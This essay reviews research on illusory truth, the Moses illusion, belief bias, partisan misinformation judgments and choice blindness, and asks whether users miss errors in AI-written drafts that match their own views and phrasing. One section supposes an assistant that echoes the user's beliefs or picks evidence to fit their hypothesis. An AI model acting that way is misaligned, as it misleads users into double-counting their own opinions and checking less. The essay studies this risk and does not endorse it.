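Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer, contrary to what psychologists long assumed. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues included false statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition also raised the truth ratings of these statements, even among people who could name the kilt when asked directly. Failing to use knowledge that one has in memory is called knowledge neglect. Paying more attention may not prevent it. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a thesis with 668 participants, a cue intended to motivate people did not reduce the effect.

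Fazio and colleagues explained their result with a model in which ease comes first and people search their memory only when a statement doesn't feel easy. In the rival model, people search their memory first and rely on ease only if they find nothing. Let K be the chance that a reader retrieves the knowledge that refutes a false statement, F the chance that ease leads them to accept it, and G the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The chance that the reader accepts the false statement is then

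Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F)G]

Ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

The two models differ greatly for a reader who knows the subject. Suppose G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. These values are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| Reader | Order | Accepts when new | Accepts when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can usually recall the right answer (K = 0.9) | Knowledge first | 5.5% | 6.5% |
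| Can usually recall the right answer (K = 0.9) | Ease first | 14.5% | 33.5% |
| Has no relevant knowledge (K = 0) | Either | 55% | 65% |

More recent evidence favors the model in which knowledge comes first. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reanalyzes seven datasets, including those of Fazio and colleagues. The original comparison had assumed that people recall relevant knowledge equally well for true and false statements. Without that assumption, the two models fitted the data about equally well, so the earlier experiments could not show which model was correct.

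The researchers then ran an experiment to distinguish the knowledge-first model from the ease-first model. They asked 198 people to rate how interesting 60 statements were, and then to judge the truth of 120 statements, half of them repeated from the first task. Some of the false statements were plausible and others were obviously wrong. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on obvious ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, and the ease-first model fitted them badly.

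In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For the claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, for example, a useful hint was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Useful hints made people much better at telling true from false, but they did not reduce the effect of repetition. So knowledge protects people a good deal, though perhaps not completely.

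The psychology researcher knows that the trial had 340 participants, but the summary says 430. If people check a statement against what they know before relying on how easily it reads, the researcher will nearly always reject 430, however familiar the rest of the sentence looks. If people rely on ease of reading first, the researcher could miss the error in a sentence written in their own phrasing.

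The dispute doesn't matter for "no effect", because the researcher has no knowledge that contradicts it. This case falls in the bottom row of the table, where ease influences judgment under both models. Searching their memory also turns up the mistaken belief itself, which supports the sentence, so an error in a blind spot can get through even without fluency.

### Connections in memory

In *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* (2017), Unkelbach and Rom doubt that ease is the main cause. They propose that the words in a statement refer to things in the reader's memory, and that the statement seems truer when it has more of these references and they fit together better. In their account, repetition works because the first reading links the references, so they are already connected at the second reading. In one of their five experiments, people were also more likely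 to believe a new statement if it shared references with statements they had read earlier.

In *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, Zhou and Ding (2025) describe the effect also occurring for conclusions that earlier statements only implied. A researcher whose notes record that a treatment failed in two clinics might more readily believe a new claim that it doesn't work in clinics generally. An assistant that draws on those notes will produce many claims like that.

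These findings suggest that shared content counts for more than shared wording, and Pillai and Fazio tested this fairly directly in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*. They collected four real headlines about each of 36 events. For some events, their 262 participants saw the same headline three times, and for others they saw three differently worded headlines. They then rated how true a set of headlines seemed, including the fourth headline for each paraphrased story and some headlines about stories that were new to them.

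Repeating a headline in different words raised belief about as much as repeating it word for word. Pillai and Fazio had predicted a larger effect for identical wording, because it makes the words as well as the meaning easier to process. Their experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points on the six-point scale. All the headlines were true, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would catch a paraphrased falsehood. Ye and colleagues also found no significant advantage for identical wording across the literature, although only 16 of their 366 results involved a change of wording.

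Nobody in these experiments read text fitted to them personally. One can still work out what each account implies for the researcher's draft:

| Sentence in the draft | If perceptual ease matters | If conceptual ease matters | If connections in memory matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No effect", in the researcher's own phrasing | Seems truer | Seems truer, because the idea is familiar | Seems truer, because it fits their other beliefs |
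| The same claim, in a stranger's phrasing | No gain | Still seems truer | Still seems truer |
| "430 participants", in the researcher's own phrasing | Seems truer | Seems truer, unless the wrong number slows them down | Little or no gain, because the number clashes with memory |

The accounts agree on the first sentence. The second separates perceptual ease from the other two accounts, and the results on paraphrase count against perceptual ease. Conceptual ease and connections in memory are harder to tell apart, and Pillai and Fazio treat their predictions about wording as the same. The two may also be parts of one process. *The illusory certainty*, a study of how confident people are in their judgments of truth, argues that an existing network of knowledge can make new information easier to process, even without repetition. If so, a claim that fits the researcher's way of thinking about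 treatments could feel easy and true the first time they read it.

### Errors that resemble the truth

In the illusory truth experiments, people judge isolated statements one at a time. Someone reading a draft is usually trying to follow what it says, and can overlook a wrong detail. The standard demonstration, from Erickson and Mattson's *From Words to Meaning* (1981), is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" About four in five people answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

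A mistake has to resemble the truth to go unnoticed. People can miss that a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah because both are Old Testament figures who received instructions from God, and both have a well-known story involving water. Hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Nixon.

The leading explanation is partial matching. A reader compares the question with the remembered story of the ark and stops once the two are similar enough, because checking every word against memory would make reading very slow and people's wording is often a little off. "Moses" is similar enough to "Noah" to go unnoticed. In *Locus of the Moses Illusion* (1991), Reder and Kusbit tested other explanations, including that people misread the name, or that they notice the mistake but answer the question they think was intended. Their results favored partial matching, and people still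 missed many errors after being told to look for them.

Given partial matching, the 430 seems easier to miss than it did before. It has the same digits as 340, is a believable size for a trial, and appears in an otherwise correct sentence, so a researcher reading for the argument might well miss it. "No effect" is close enough to the correct wording that even a researcher who understands the difference could miss it on a quick reading.

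Expertise helps people notice false details, but they still miss some. In *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion* (2017), Cantor and Marsh gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both subjects, some of which contained a false detail. One asked in which US state the forty-niners had searched for oil, when they were looking for gold. The students, who had been told to watch for errors, caught more in their own subject than in the other, but still missed some, even when the wrong words were in bold and underlined. They can hardly have skipped those words, so they must have failed to compare them properly with what they knew.

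This result counts against a simple version of the claim about tailored errors. Each student was an expert on one set of questions and knew less about the other, and students did better on the set they knew well. Text about one's own subject is presumably easier to read, but any harm from that ease was smaller than the benefit of knowing more. Users should therefore usually be better than outsiders at catching mistakes that contradict what they know. The experiment did not include mistakes that the experts believed.

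### When ease is a good guide

Relying on ease is often sensible. Reber and Unkelbach argued in 2010 that people meet true statements more often than false ones, so a statement that feels familiar is more likely to be true. A reader who feels that a statement is easy should update according to

odds that it is true = prior odds × P(easy | true) / P(easy | false)

Suppose a reader finds 30% of true statements easy to read, but only 10% of false ones. Finding a statement easy to read then triples the odds that it is true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, a 2025 preprint, makes a related argument with a formal model in which people form more accurate beliefs by trusting repeated statements more, as long as the source is credible.

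Personalization could make ease of reading a weaker cue to truth. If an assistant phrases everything in the user's terms, correct and incorrect statements both become easier to read. If the figures rose to 80% and 75%, the ratio would fall to about 1.07, and ease would barely help the user tell correct statements from incorrect ones. Ease could even mislead the user if the assistant's mistakes came mostly from the user's own misconceptions, because those mistakes would feel the most familiar.

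People can learn to interpret ease of reading differently. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants learned to associate ease with falsehood, after which repeated statements seemed less true to them. The effect of repetition also depends on what people are asked to judge. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make information seem more fake when people are judging whether it is fake. But a user can only learn that ease is no longer informative by finding out which easy sentences were wrong, and they don't find out about the errors in their blind spots. They may not suspect a problem either. In *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2024) report that people underestimate how much repetition affects judgments of truth, especially their own.

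The claim that a reader's own style makes a false statement more believable is still an extrapolation. The experiments described above gave everyone text from the same pool and varied how often they saw it or how it looked. An experimenter could test the claim by collecting writing from each participant, phrasing the same falsehoods in that person's style and in another participant's, and measuring reading speed and judgments of truth. Style alone may well have very little effect on belief, since large differences in contrast changed reading speed without changing belief. The case is stronger for errors that repeat a user's ideas, because repeated ideas seem truer even in new words.

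## Do people check less when a claim agrees with what they believe?

A statement can seem true because it reads easily or because it agrees with what the reader already believes. Psychologists call the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable "belief bias". If people also check claims that match their beliefs less carefully, users will be poor at catching errors from an assistant that shares their opinions. Experiments clearly show that people accept such claims more readily. It is harder to establish that people check them less, and part of the extra trust is reasonable.

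### Belief and logic

The standard experiments ask people to set their beliefs aside and judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages on topics such as smoking and police dogs. The students had to treat everything in the passage as true and say whether a conclusion necessarily followed. In one passage, the premises were that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes.

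The conclusion is true but does not follow. If the only addictive things in the world were expensive cigarettes, both premises could still hold and the conclusion would be false. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" produces an argument with the same structure and a conclusion that few people believe, namely that some cigarettes are not addictive. Evans and colleagues could therefore vary belief and logic separately. Across three experiments, the students accepted these shares of the arguments:

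| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, participants caught 92% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but only 8% of those with believable ones. Students in the third experiment still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, even though the instructions stressed that they should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage. Few of them probably cared much about conclusions such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes", so belief bias does not seem to require strong feelings.

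Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a conclusion uncritically if they agree with it, and examine the logic only if they don't. Psychologists call this selective scrutiny. If this account is right, the psychology researcher would check the reasoning behind a claim that the treatment helped, but not behind a claim that it had no effect.

Another possible explanation is that people misunderstand logical necessity. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compare this with selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The premises about cigarettes neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out, and in such cases people may feel free to go by what they believe. The materials may also have contributed to the effect. Other students had rated the believable conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point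 below the middle, so belief favoured accepting believable conclusions more strongly than it favoured rejecting unbelievable ones.

*Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, an inspection-time study, found that people needed extra time when belief and logic pointed to different answers. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, also found slower and less accurate answers on such arguments, in an experiment with 157 participants. An invalid argument with a believable conclusion is one of these conflicts, and people should get through it quickly if they skip the logic whenever they agree with the conclusion. The extra time therefore suggests that many people register that something is wrong with the argument, even if they go on to accept it.

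This is less encouraging about tailored errors than it sounds, because the researcher knows nothing that conflicts with "no effect" and so has no reason to question it.

### Worse reasoning or a looser threshold

In all three experiments, the gap between how often people accepted valid and invalid arguments was smaller when the conclusions were believable (0, 20 and 24 percentage points) than when they were unbelievable (38, 49 and 47 points). Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) write in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* that nearly every theory took this pattern to mean that belief changes how well people reason. In signal detection terms, these theories imply that people have lower sensitivity when they believe the conclusion, meaning they are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

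Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged this reading in 2010. A gap in percentage points is a poor measure of sensitivity because it shrinks as acceptance approaches 0% or 100%. Suppose someone's sensitivity is d′ = 1 for every argument. With a loose threshold, they might accept 92% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, a gap of 26 points. With a stricter threshold, they might accept 54% and 18%, a gap of 36 points, without reasoning any better. Dube and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer, which lets researchers estimate sensitivity at several thresholds. They concluded that belief made people more willing to say "valid" but did not affect their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Klauer and Kellen disputed the analysis in 2011.

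Trippas and colleagues combined 22 studies that collected confidence ratings from 993 people in total. Belief had no general effect on sensitivity, though it seemed to affect some people's. *The neural correlates of belief bias* summarizes earlier work in which belief affected both accuracy and the threshold when people with higher cognitive ability judged complex arguments without a time limit. One explanation is that capable reasoners try harder to find fault with conclusions they disbelieve.

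The threshold alone does not easily explain the 1983 results. Calculating d′ from the percentages in the table gives 0, 0.7 and 0.9 for believable conclusions, and 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. These figures are rough, since each of the 120 students judged only one or two arguments of each kind and pooling different people's answers can distort d′.

Researchers can also remove the threshold from the comparison by showing people two arguments and asking which one is valid, because a general readiness to say "valid" then favors neither. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, belief made no detectable difference when people could see both arguments together. When they could view only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) nevertheless defend the threshold explanation in *Belief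 bias is response bias*, using a signal detection model in which people decide in two steps. Belief loosens the threshold in nearly all of this work, but sensitivity falls only in some people and some tasks.

Trippas and colleagues point out that a looser threshold in the model could mean either that a person demands less of believable arguments or that believable arguments seem stronger to them. In both cases, the person accepts more valid and more invalid arguments, but the response to a warning would probably differ. Someone who knows they have been lenient can become stricter, while someone who finds the argument strong may think they are already being strict.

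### When people stop checking

These experiments record which arguments people accept and, in a few cases, how long people take. Peter Ditto and David Lopez looked more directly at when people decide they have seen enough. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* relays the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of their 1992 study.

Participants believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. People for whom this was bad news waited much longer to accept the result than people for whom it was good news.

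Decision Science News also covers another experiment, in which people judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information that they could read one card at a time. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept turning cards over, apparently looking for something better.

Ditto and Lopez varied what people wanted to be true, which is not always what they believe. The psychology researcher may believe the treatment failed but wish it had worked, since a successful trial is easier to publish. That wish would give them a reason to check "no effect" more carefully. Expectation could also explain part of the wait in the saliva experiment. A person who feels well has some reason to doubt a strip that indicates a disease, even if they don't care about the answer.

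Edwards and Smith (1996) report that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their existing views, produced more objections to them and judged them weaker. This is fairly good evidence that people check less when they agree, at least with arguments about controversial issues. A sentence in a draft gives readers less to examine, because it usually states a result without the reasoning behind it.

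### Political headlines

Misinformation studies have far more participants and often separate sensitivity from the threshold. In a typical experiment, Democrats and Republicans read true and false headlines, some favoring one party and some the other, and say whether each is true. A headline that favors the reader's own party counts as agreeing with the reader's beliefs.

Batailler, Brannon and colleagues reanalyzed two large studies of this kind in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. People set a lower bar for judging a headline true when it suited their politics. They were also somewhat better at telling whether those headlines were true, perhaps because they knew more about stories that favored their side.

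Those headlines came with their sources, so people could have been judging the publisher instead of the claim. In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke removed the sources. In their first experiment, 373 people each read 60 headlines, and half judged whether the headlines were true. Agreement had a very large effect on the threshold and no significant effect on sensitivity. Over four experiments with 2,423 people, the bias increased with people's confidence, and people with high sensitivity were no less biased than others.

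The largest analysis, *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), pooled 256,337 judgments by 11,561 Americans in 31 studies. Agreement loosened the threshold for accepting a claim by 0.29 on the scale of their model (plausible range 0.22 to 0.37). The estimate for sensitivity was 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20). Sultan and colleagues conclude that agreement "had no effect" on sensitivity, which is the same mistake as in the researcher's draft. The range includes zero but fits a small improvement better. It gives no sign that people become worse at telling true from false when they agree with a claim.

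The effect on the catch rate can still be large. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, had 274 Americans judge 80 headlines. Average sensitivity was d′ = 0.52, and the threshold differed by 0.66 between agreeing and disagreeing headlines. Someone with exactly these average values would accept about the following shares:

| Headline | Agrees with the reader | Disagrees with the reader |
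|---|---|---|
| True | 58% | 33% |
| False | 38% | 17% |

This reader catches 62% of the false headlines that agree with their beliefs and 83% of those that disagree, although their sensitivity is the same for both. They also reject two-thirds of the true headlines that disagree with their beliefs, which is their most common mistake.

These experiments compare people who agree with a claim to people who disagree with it, but a stranger who reads the researcher's summary may have no opinion about the treatment. If the threshold for neutral claims lies halfway between the other two, the stranger would catch about 74% of the false headlines, and the gap between the user and the stranger would be 12 points instead of 21. The halfway point is an assumption, and people might treat neutral claims almost like agreeable ones.

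Familiarity may explain some of the apparent effect of agreement. Sultan and colleagues note that people have probably seen more news that suits their politics, and people had a much looser threshold for accepting headlines they recognized (an effect of 1.03, in a separate analysis of six studies). When an assistant repeats a claim from the user's notes, the claim is familiar and also fits the user's beliefs, so it would be hard to tell which made the user accept it.

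Participants in the headline studies judged from memory and mostly had no reason to look anything up, so the results show what people accept, not how much they check. Party loyalty may also produce a stronger bias than a professional habit like the researcher's. The experiments on logic suggest that some bias would remain without party loyalty, because those arguments had nothing to do with the students' identity.

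### Inattention

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand concluded in 2019 that people fall for fake news more through "lazy thinking" than through partisan bias. They gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. People who scored well were better at telling real news from fake news, and they rated fake headlines as less accurate whether or not the headlines suited their politics.

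In a later review, Pennycook and Rand (2021) also object to treating a high level of belief as a failure to tell true from false. They distinguish discernment, or how much more people believe true news than false news, from overall belief, or how much they believe news of either kind. People can believe more of the news that suits them without being any worse at discerning its truth. The objection is fair for accuracy in general, but users will still accept more of an assistant's mistakes when those mistakes fit what they believe.

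Batailler and colleagues reanalyzed the data behind the 2019 conclusion and found that both explanations could be correct. People who scored well on the test had higher sensitivity, as Pennycook and Rand had said, but they favored headlines that matched their beliefs as much as everyone else did. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* similarly reports that hurrying people lowered their sensitivity but left the effect of agreement largely unchanged.

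Some evidence suggests that careful thinkers are more biased. In the pooled data of Sultan and colleagues, people who scored higher on the reflection test lowered their threshold for accepting a claim more when it agreed with their beliefs. The difference was modest, and Batailler and colleagues did not find it, so Sultan and colleagues advise caution.

If these results apply to drafts, asking the researcher to slow down should help them catch more mistakes in general, including the 430, but do little to narrow the gap between how often they catch mistakes that fit their beliefs and mistakes that don't. Inattention doesn't explain why a careless user would miss tailored errors in particular, since it would make them miss errors of every kind.

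### Why trusting an agreeing source can be rational

People can reasonably accept a claim on less evidence when it fits a belief they have good reasons to hold. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* notes that it is unclear whether partisan bias comes from motivated thinking or from making the best use of prior knowledge.

Hubeny and colleagues tried to learn what causes the bias by testing which traits predict it. If people protect beliefs that make them feel good, those with low self-esteem might show more bias. If the bias comes from firmly held beliefs, people who readily admit that they could be wrong might show less. None of the traits they measured predicted the bias consistently across political headlines and claims about COVID-19 vaccines, so its cause remains an open question.

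The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro extended the rational argument in their 2006 paper *Media Bias and Reputation*. They showed that people who are unsure how good a news source is should think better of it when its reports match what they already believe, because a good source tends to report the truth and people's beliefs are their best guide to what is true. The same reasoning applies to an assistant.

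Suppose a user believes a claim, A, with probability 0.8. A source is equally likely to be reliable, in which case it is right 90% of the time, or a guesser that is right 50% of the time. The user thinks that a reliable source would say A with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and that a guesser would say A with probability 0.5. If the source does say A, Bayes' rule gives

P(reliable | says A) = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.37 / 0.62 ≈ 0.60

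On average, a source of this kind is right 70% of the time, so the user's belief in the claim becomes

P(A | says A) = (0.8 × 0.7) / 0.62 ≈ 0.90

The same steps give the results when the source says the opposite:

| What the source says | User's trust that it is reliable | User's belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 80% |
| A | 60% | 90% |
| Not-A | 34% | 63% |

The user in this example has no wish for A to be true and reasons correctly, but still trusts the source more when it agrees with them and less when it disagrees. An honest, reliable source would contradict this user 26% of the time, and each contradiction would lower the user's trust in it, even if the source was right.

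Now suppose the source echoes the user. It would have said A whether or not A was true, so its answer is no evidence for A, and the probability of A is still 0.80. The user, who puts it at 0.90, will be wrong one time in five rather than the one time in ten they expect.

That miscalculation can lead to less checking. If the effort of looking up a claim is 15% as bad as leaving an error in place, the claim is worth checking when it has a 20% chance of being wrong, but not when it has a 10% chance. A user who estimates the chance at 10% would not check, which would be the right decision if the source were independent.

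The mistake grows each time the source agrees with the user on a new and unrelated question of the same difficulty, because each agreement raises the user's estimated odds that the source is reliable by a factor of 0.74/0.5, or 1.48. After five agreements, the user thinks the source is 88% likely to be reliable, and after ten, 98%. When it agrees on an eleventh question, the user's confidence in their answer rises from 80% to 97%, but if the source has been echoing the user all along, it should stay at 80%. An assistant that selects real evidence to fit the user's hypothesis can mislead a careful reasoner in a similar way.

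If a user thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable, a guesser or an echo that repeats the user's own belief, agreement raises the probability that it is an echo from 33% to 45%. The probability that it is reliable stays at about 33%, so agreement is no longer a reason to think the source is reliable. The user's belief in A rises only to 86%.

### Bias or a false assumption

How much of the effect is bias depends on the task. In the logic experiments, people were told to accept the premises and judge only whether the conclusion followed, so accepting an invalid argument because they believed its conclusion was an error. It is also an error to stop looking at evidence because one dislikes the person it is about. The results on political headlines probably reflect both bias and reasonable use of prior knowledge, and the experiments can't determine how much of each.

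It is reasonable to trust a source more when it agrees with you if it reached its answer independently. An assistant that has read the user's notes has not, so a user who treats its agreement as independent evidence counts their own opinion twice. The user is already reasoning correctly from what they know, so more careful reasoning won't correct the mistake unless they also learn where the answer came from.

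An experiment could separate these two parts of the effect. Researchers could give everyone the same mistaken answer that agrees with their views, and tell half of them that the assistant had first read what they believed. If people were reasoning soundly from the false assumption that the assistant had reached its answer independently, those who were told should trust the answer less and check it more. If they accepted it as readily as the others, the cause would more likely be belief bias, or that the claim already seemed true to them. Both parts could apply to a researcher who sees "no effect" in a summary of their own trial, because they were already convinced and the assistant seems to have reached the same conclusion independently.

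## Are people worse at catching mistakes that resemble their own?

Many writers find it harder to proofread their own work than someone else's, supposedly because they see the words they meant to write instead of the ones on the page. If so, a user might miss mistakes in an assistant's draft because it sounds like them. A mistake can also resemble the user's own in substance, by repeating a flaw in their reasoning or attributing to them something they could easily have said or done. The evidence that people miss slips in familiar writing is weak. There is stronger evidence that they miss flaws in reasoning like their own and false claims about themselves, though hardly any of it involves AI.

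### Slips in familiar text

The best experimental support for the writers' complaint comes from a 1993 study in which students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life and proofread it 20 minutes later. They missed more errors, such as "student like" for "student life", than students who proofread an unfamiliar essay by someone else.

Students who had studied a correct copy of another person's essay before proofreading it caught more errors than students seeing the essay for the first time, so familiarity alone did not explain why writers have difficulty proofreading their own work. The results of a second experiment, which left two weeks between writing and proofreading, suggested that writers have this difficulty because they know their text extremely well, not because they wrote it.

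In other experiments, familiarity helped. Levy and Begin (1984), in *Proofreading familiar text*, report that people found errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. Levy and Begin concluded that these readers still processed both the look and the meaning of the words instead of skimming. In their view, a familiar passage takes less effort to read, which leaves more attention for the errors.

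Reading a passage is different from writing it, but some results for people's own writing are similar. In a 2009 experiment, a computer program replaced small words such as "of" and "the" with other real words, both in a passage the participant had written and in one by another person. Participants were better at spotting the errors in their own passage, perhaps because a word that doesn't belong stands out in a text one knows well. The results also suggested that substantially changing the typescript could reduce this advantage by making the text less familiar.

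*Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?* describes a simpler test. Each of 36 people wrote an essay, then searched both it and another person's essay for a particular letter. They missed the letter less often in their own essay. Finding a letter differs from noticing a wrong word, but this result counts against the idea that writers barely look at their own words.

Two eye-tracking experiments from 2022 did not settle the question. In the first, people were not detectably worse at proofreading their own writing. In the second, people who had studied their text until they knew it very well showed a weak disadvantage that was not statistically significant, so a small effect remains possible. The kind of error made a clearer difference. People missed wrong words more often than misspellings, and wrong function words more often than wrong content words. Those who spent longer on the task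 caught more errors.

Part of the disagreement may come from how people got to know the text. In experiments from 2005, all kinds of preparation made people proofread faster, but accuracy improved only if they had not composed any text themselves. Composing also made the text feel most familiar. A writer may expect the next word so strongly that they see it even when it isn't there. People also proofread less accurately when the rest of a sentence makes a word easy to predict. The effect should fade as the writer forgets the exact wording, which would explain why a two-week delay might matter. But this doesn't explain everything, because the participants in 2009 did better on passages they had written themselves.

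All of these experiments used slips, which conflict with what the writer meant to say. A writer who meant "student life" can correct "student like" as soon as they see it, but the psychology researcher would find nothing to correct in "no effect", because they believe it. So these experiments test how well people catch mistakes in text that resembles their own, and provide little evidence about mistakes they would also have made.

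There is no good evidence that users are worse at catching slips in text that resembles their own. Any disadvantage is probably small and greatest soon after writing. The researcher didn't write the assistant's draft, so they should not have the extreme familiarity that seemed to cause trouble in 1993. They might still miss the 430, as people miss "Moses" in the question about the ark, but
 having their own phrasing around it probably doesn't make this much more likely.

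### Flaws in one's own reasoning

People can usually see that a slip is wrong once they notice it, but they often still find their own bad reasoning sound when they reread it. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would judge their own arguments differently if they thought somebody else had written them.

In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation, supposedly from another participant. They could change their answer if the explanation convinced them.

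For one problem, the reminder was false. If someone had been wrong, the researchers gave the correct answer as the one they had chosen, and if someone had been right, the researchers gave the most common wrong answer. The answer and explanation attributed to another participant were the person's own, from a few minutes earlier.

When the researchers later described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it, and the main analysis excluded them. The remaining participants rejected 56% of their own arguments, including 66% of those for wrong answers and 41% of those for correct answers, so the share of people with the correct answer rose from 41% to 62%.

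The second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier step. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it, and could change their answer. The researchers then played the same trick, which 46% said they had noticed. The results for those who hadn't noticed show how little people questioned their answers while defending them. The last two columns use the formulas for sensitivity (d′) and the threshold (c), counting a rejected wrong answer as a hit.

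| What people were doing | Rejected a wrong answer | Rejected a correct answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying their own intuitive answer | 20% | 24% | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Judging their own argument as another person's | 69% | 43% | 0.7 | −0.2 |

These values are rough because they pool one judgment from each of 86 people. They suggest that people became both stricter and better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When justifying an answer, they changed correct answers about as often as wrong ones. When they thought the argument was someone else's, they could tell the two apart to some degree, but they also rejected more than two-fifths of their own correct arguments.

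These numbers have three limitations. People who had answered correctly were much more likely to notice the trick (61% against 30% in the second experiment), so those who didn't notice had done worse than average on the problem. Some people who said they had noticed probably hadn't, because only 32% of them in the first experiment and 40% in the second could say which problem the researchers had altered. Participants also always saw a correct answer beside a wrong one, and choosing between the two may be easier than finding a flaw in an argument when no alternative is shown.

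The trick made people think both that someone else had written the argument and that they disagreed with it. Either belief could have prompted the extra scrutiny, and this is the most important limitation in applying the result to tailored errors.

When an assistant repeats a user's reasoning, only the apparent author changes. Suppose a researcher's notes conclude that a treatment has no effect and that the next trial should test something else, and the assistant later recommends the same thing for the same reason. If people are more critical of an argument simply because it seems to come from someone else, the researcher might examine the recommendation more closely than they examined their own notes, which would help them catch a flaw in the reasoning.

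But if people look harder only when they disagree, the new label won't help, because the researcher still agrees with the conclusion. Trouche and colleagues favor this explanation, arguing that people evaluate an argument superficially whenever they share its conclusion, whether the argument is their own or someone else's. The label might even do harm if the researcher takes the recommendation as independent support for what they already thought.

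An experimenter could test this by showing people their own arguments and telling half of them that an AI wrote the arguments, without changing anyone's recorded answers. If that half found more of the flaws than the other half, believing that an AI wrote an argument would be enough to restore scrutiny. A third group could judge other people's arguments for conclusions they agreed with, to show whether people's own mistakes are harder to catch for reasons other than agreement with the conclusion.

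The evidence on reasoning therefore supports the claim better than the evidence on slips does. People accept flawed arguments of their own that they would often reject from someone they disagreed with. If agreement is what makes them careless, they would probably also accept those arguments from an assistant, though this is an extrapolation. In that case, a stranger who doesn't share the researcher's conclusion should be more likely to question it.

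### Records of one's own choices

The trick in these experiments depends on choice blindness, a person's failure to notice that the outcome of a choice differs from what they chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on it. People chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. On three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

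A preference between two strangers' faces may be too slight to remember, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, studied moral opinions instead. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about issues in the news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

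The questionnaire had a slip of paper lightly glued to its first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and exposed reversed versions of some statements. "Permitted" might become "forbidden", for example, while the participant's rating stayed the same and so now expressed the opposite of their opinion. The experimenter then asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings.

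69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants who noticed a reversal generally thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

People noticed more reversals of opinions they had rated strongly, but they still missed 31% of reversals when the original rating was at either end of the scale. Hall and colleagues point out that strong ratings also moved further when reversed, which may have made those reversals easier to notice. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than others. Politically active people noticed reversals more often in statements about current issues than in ones about abstract principles, which suggests that involvement in a subject helps somewhat.

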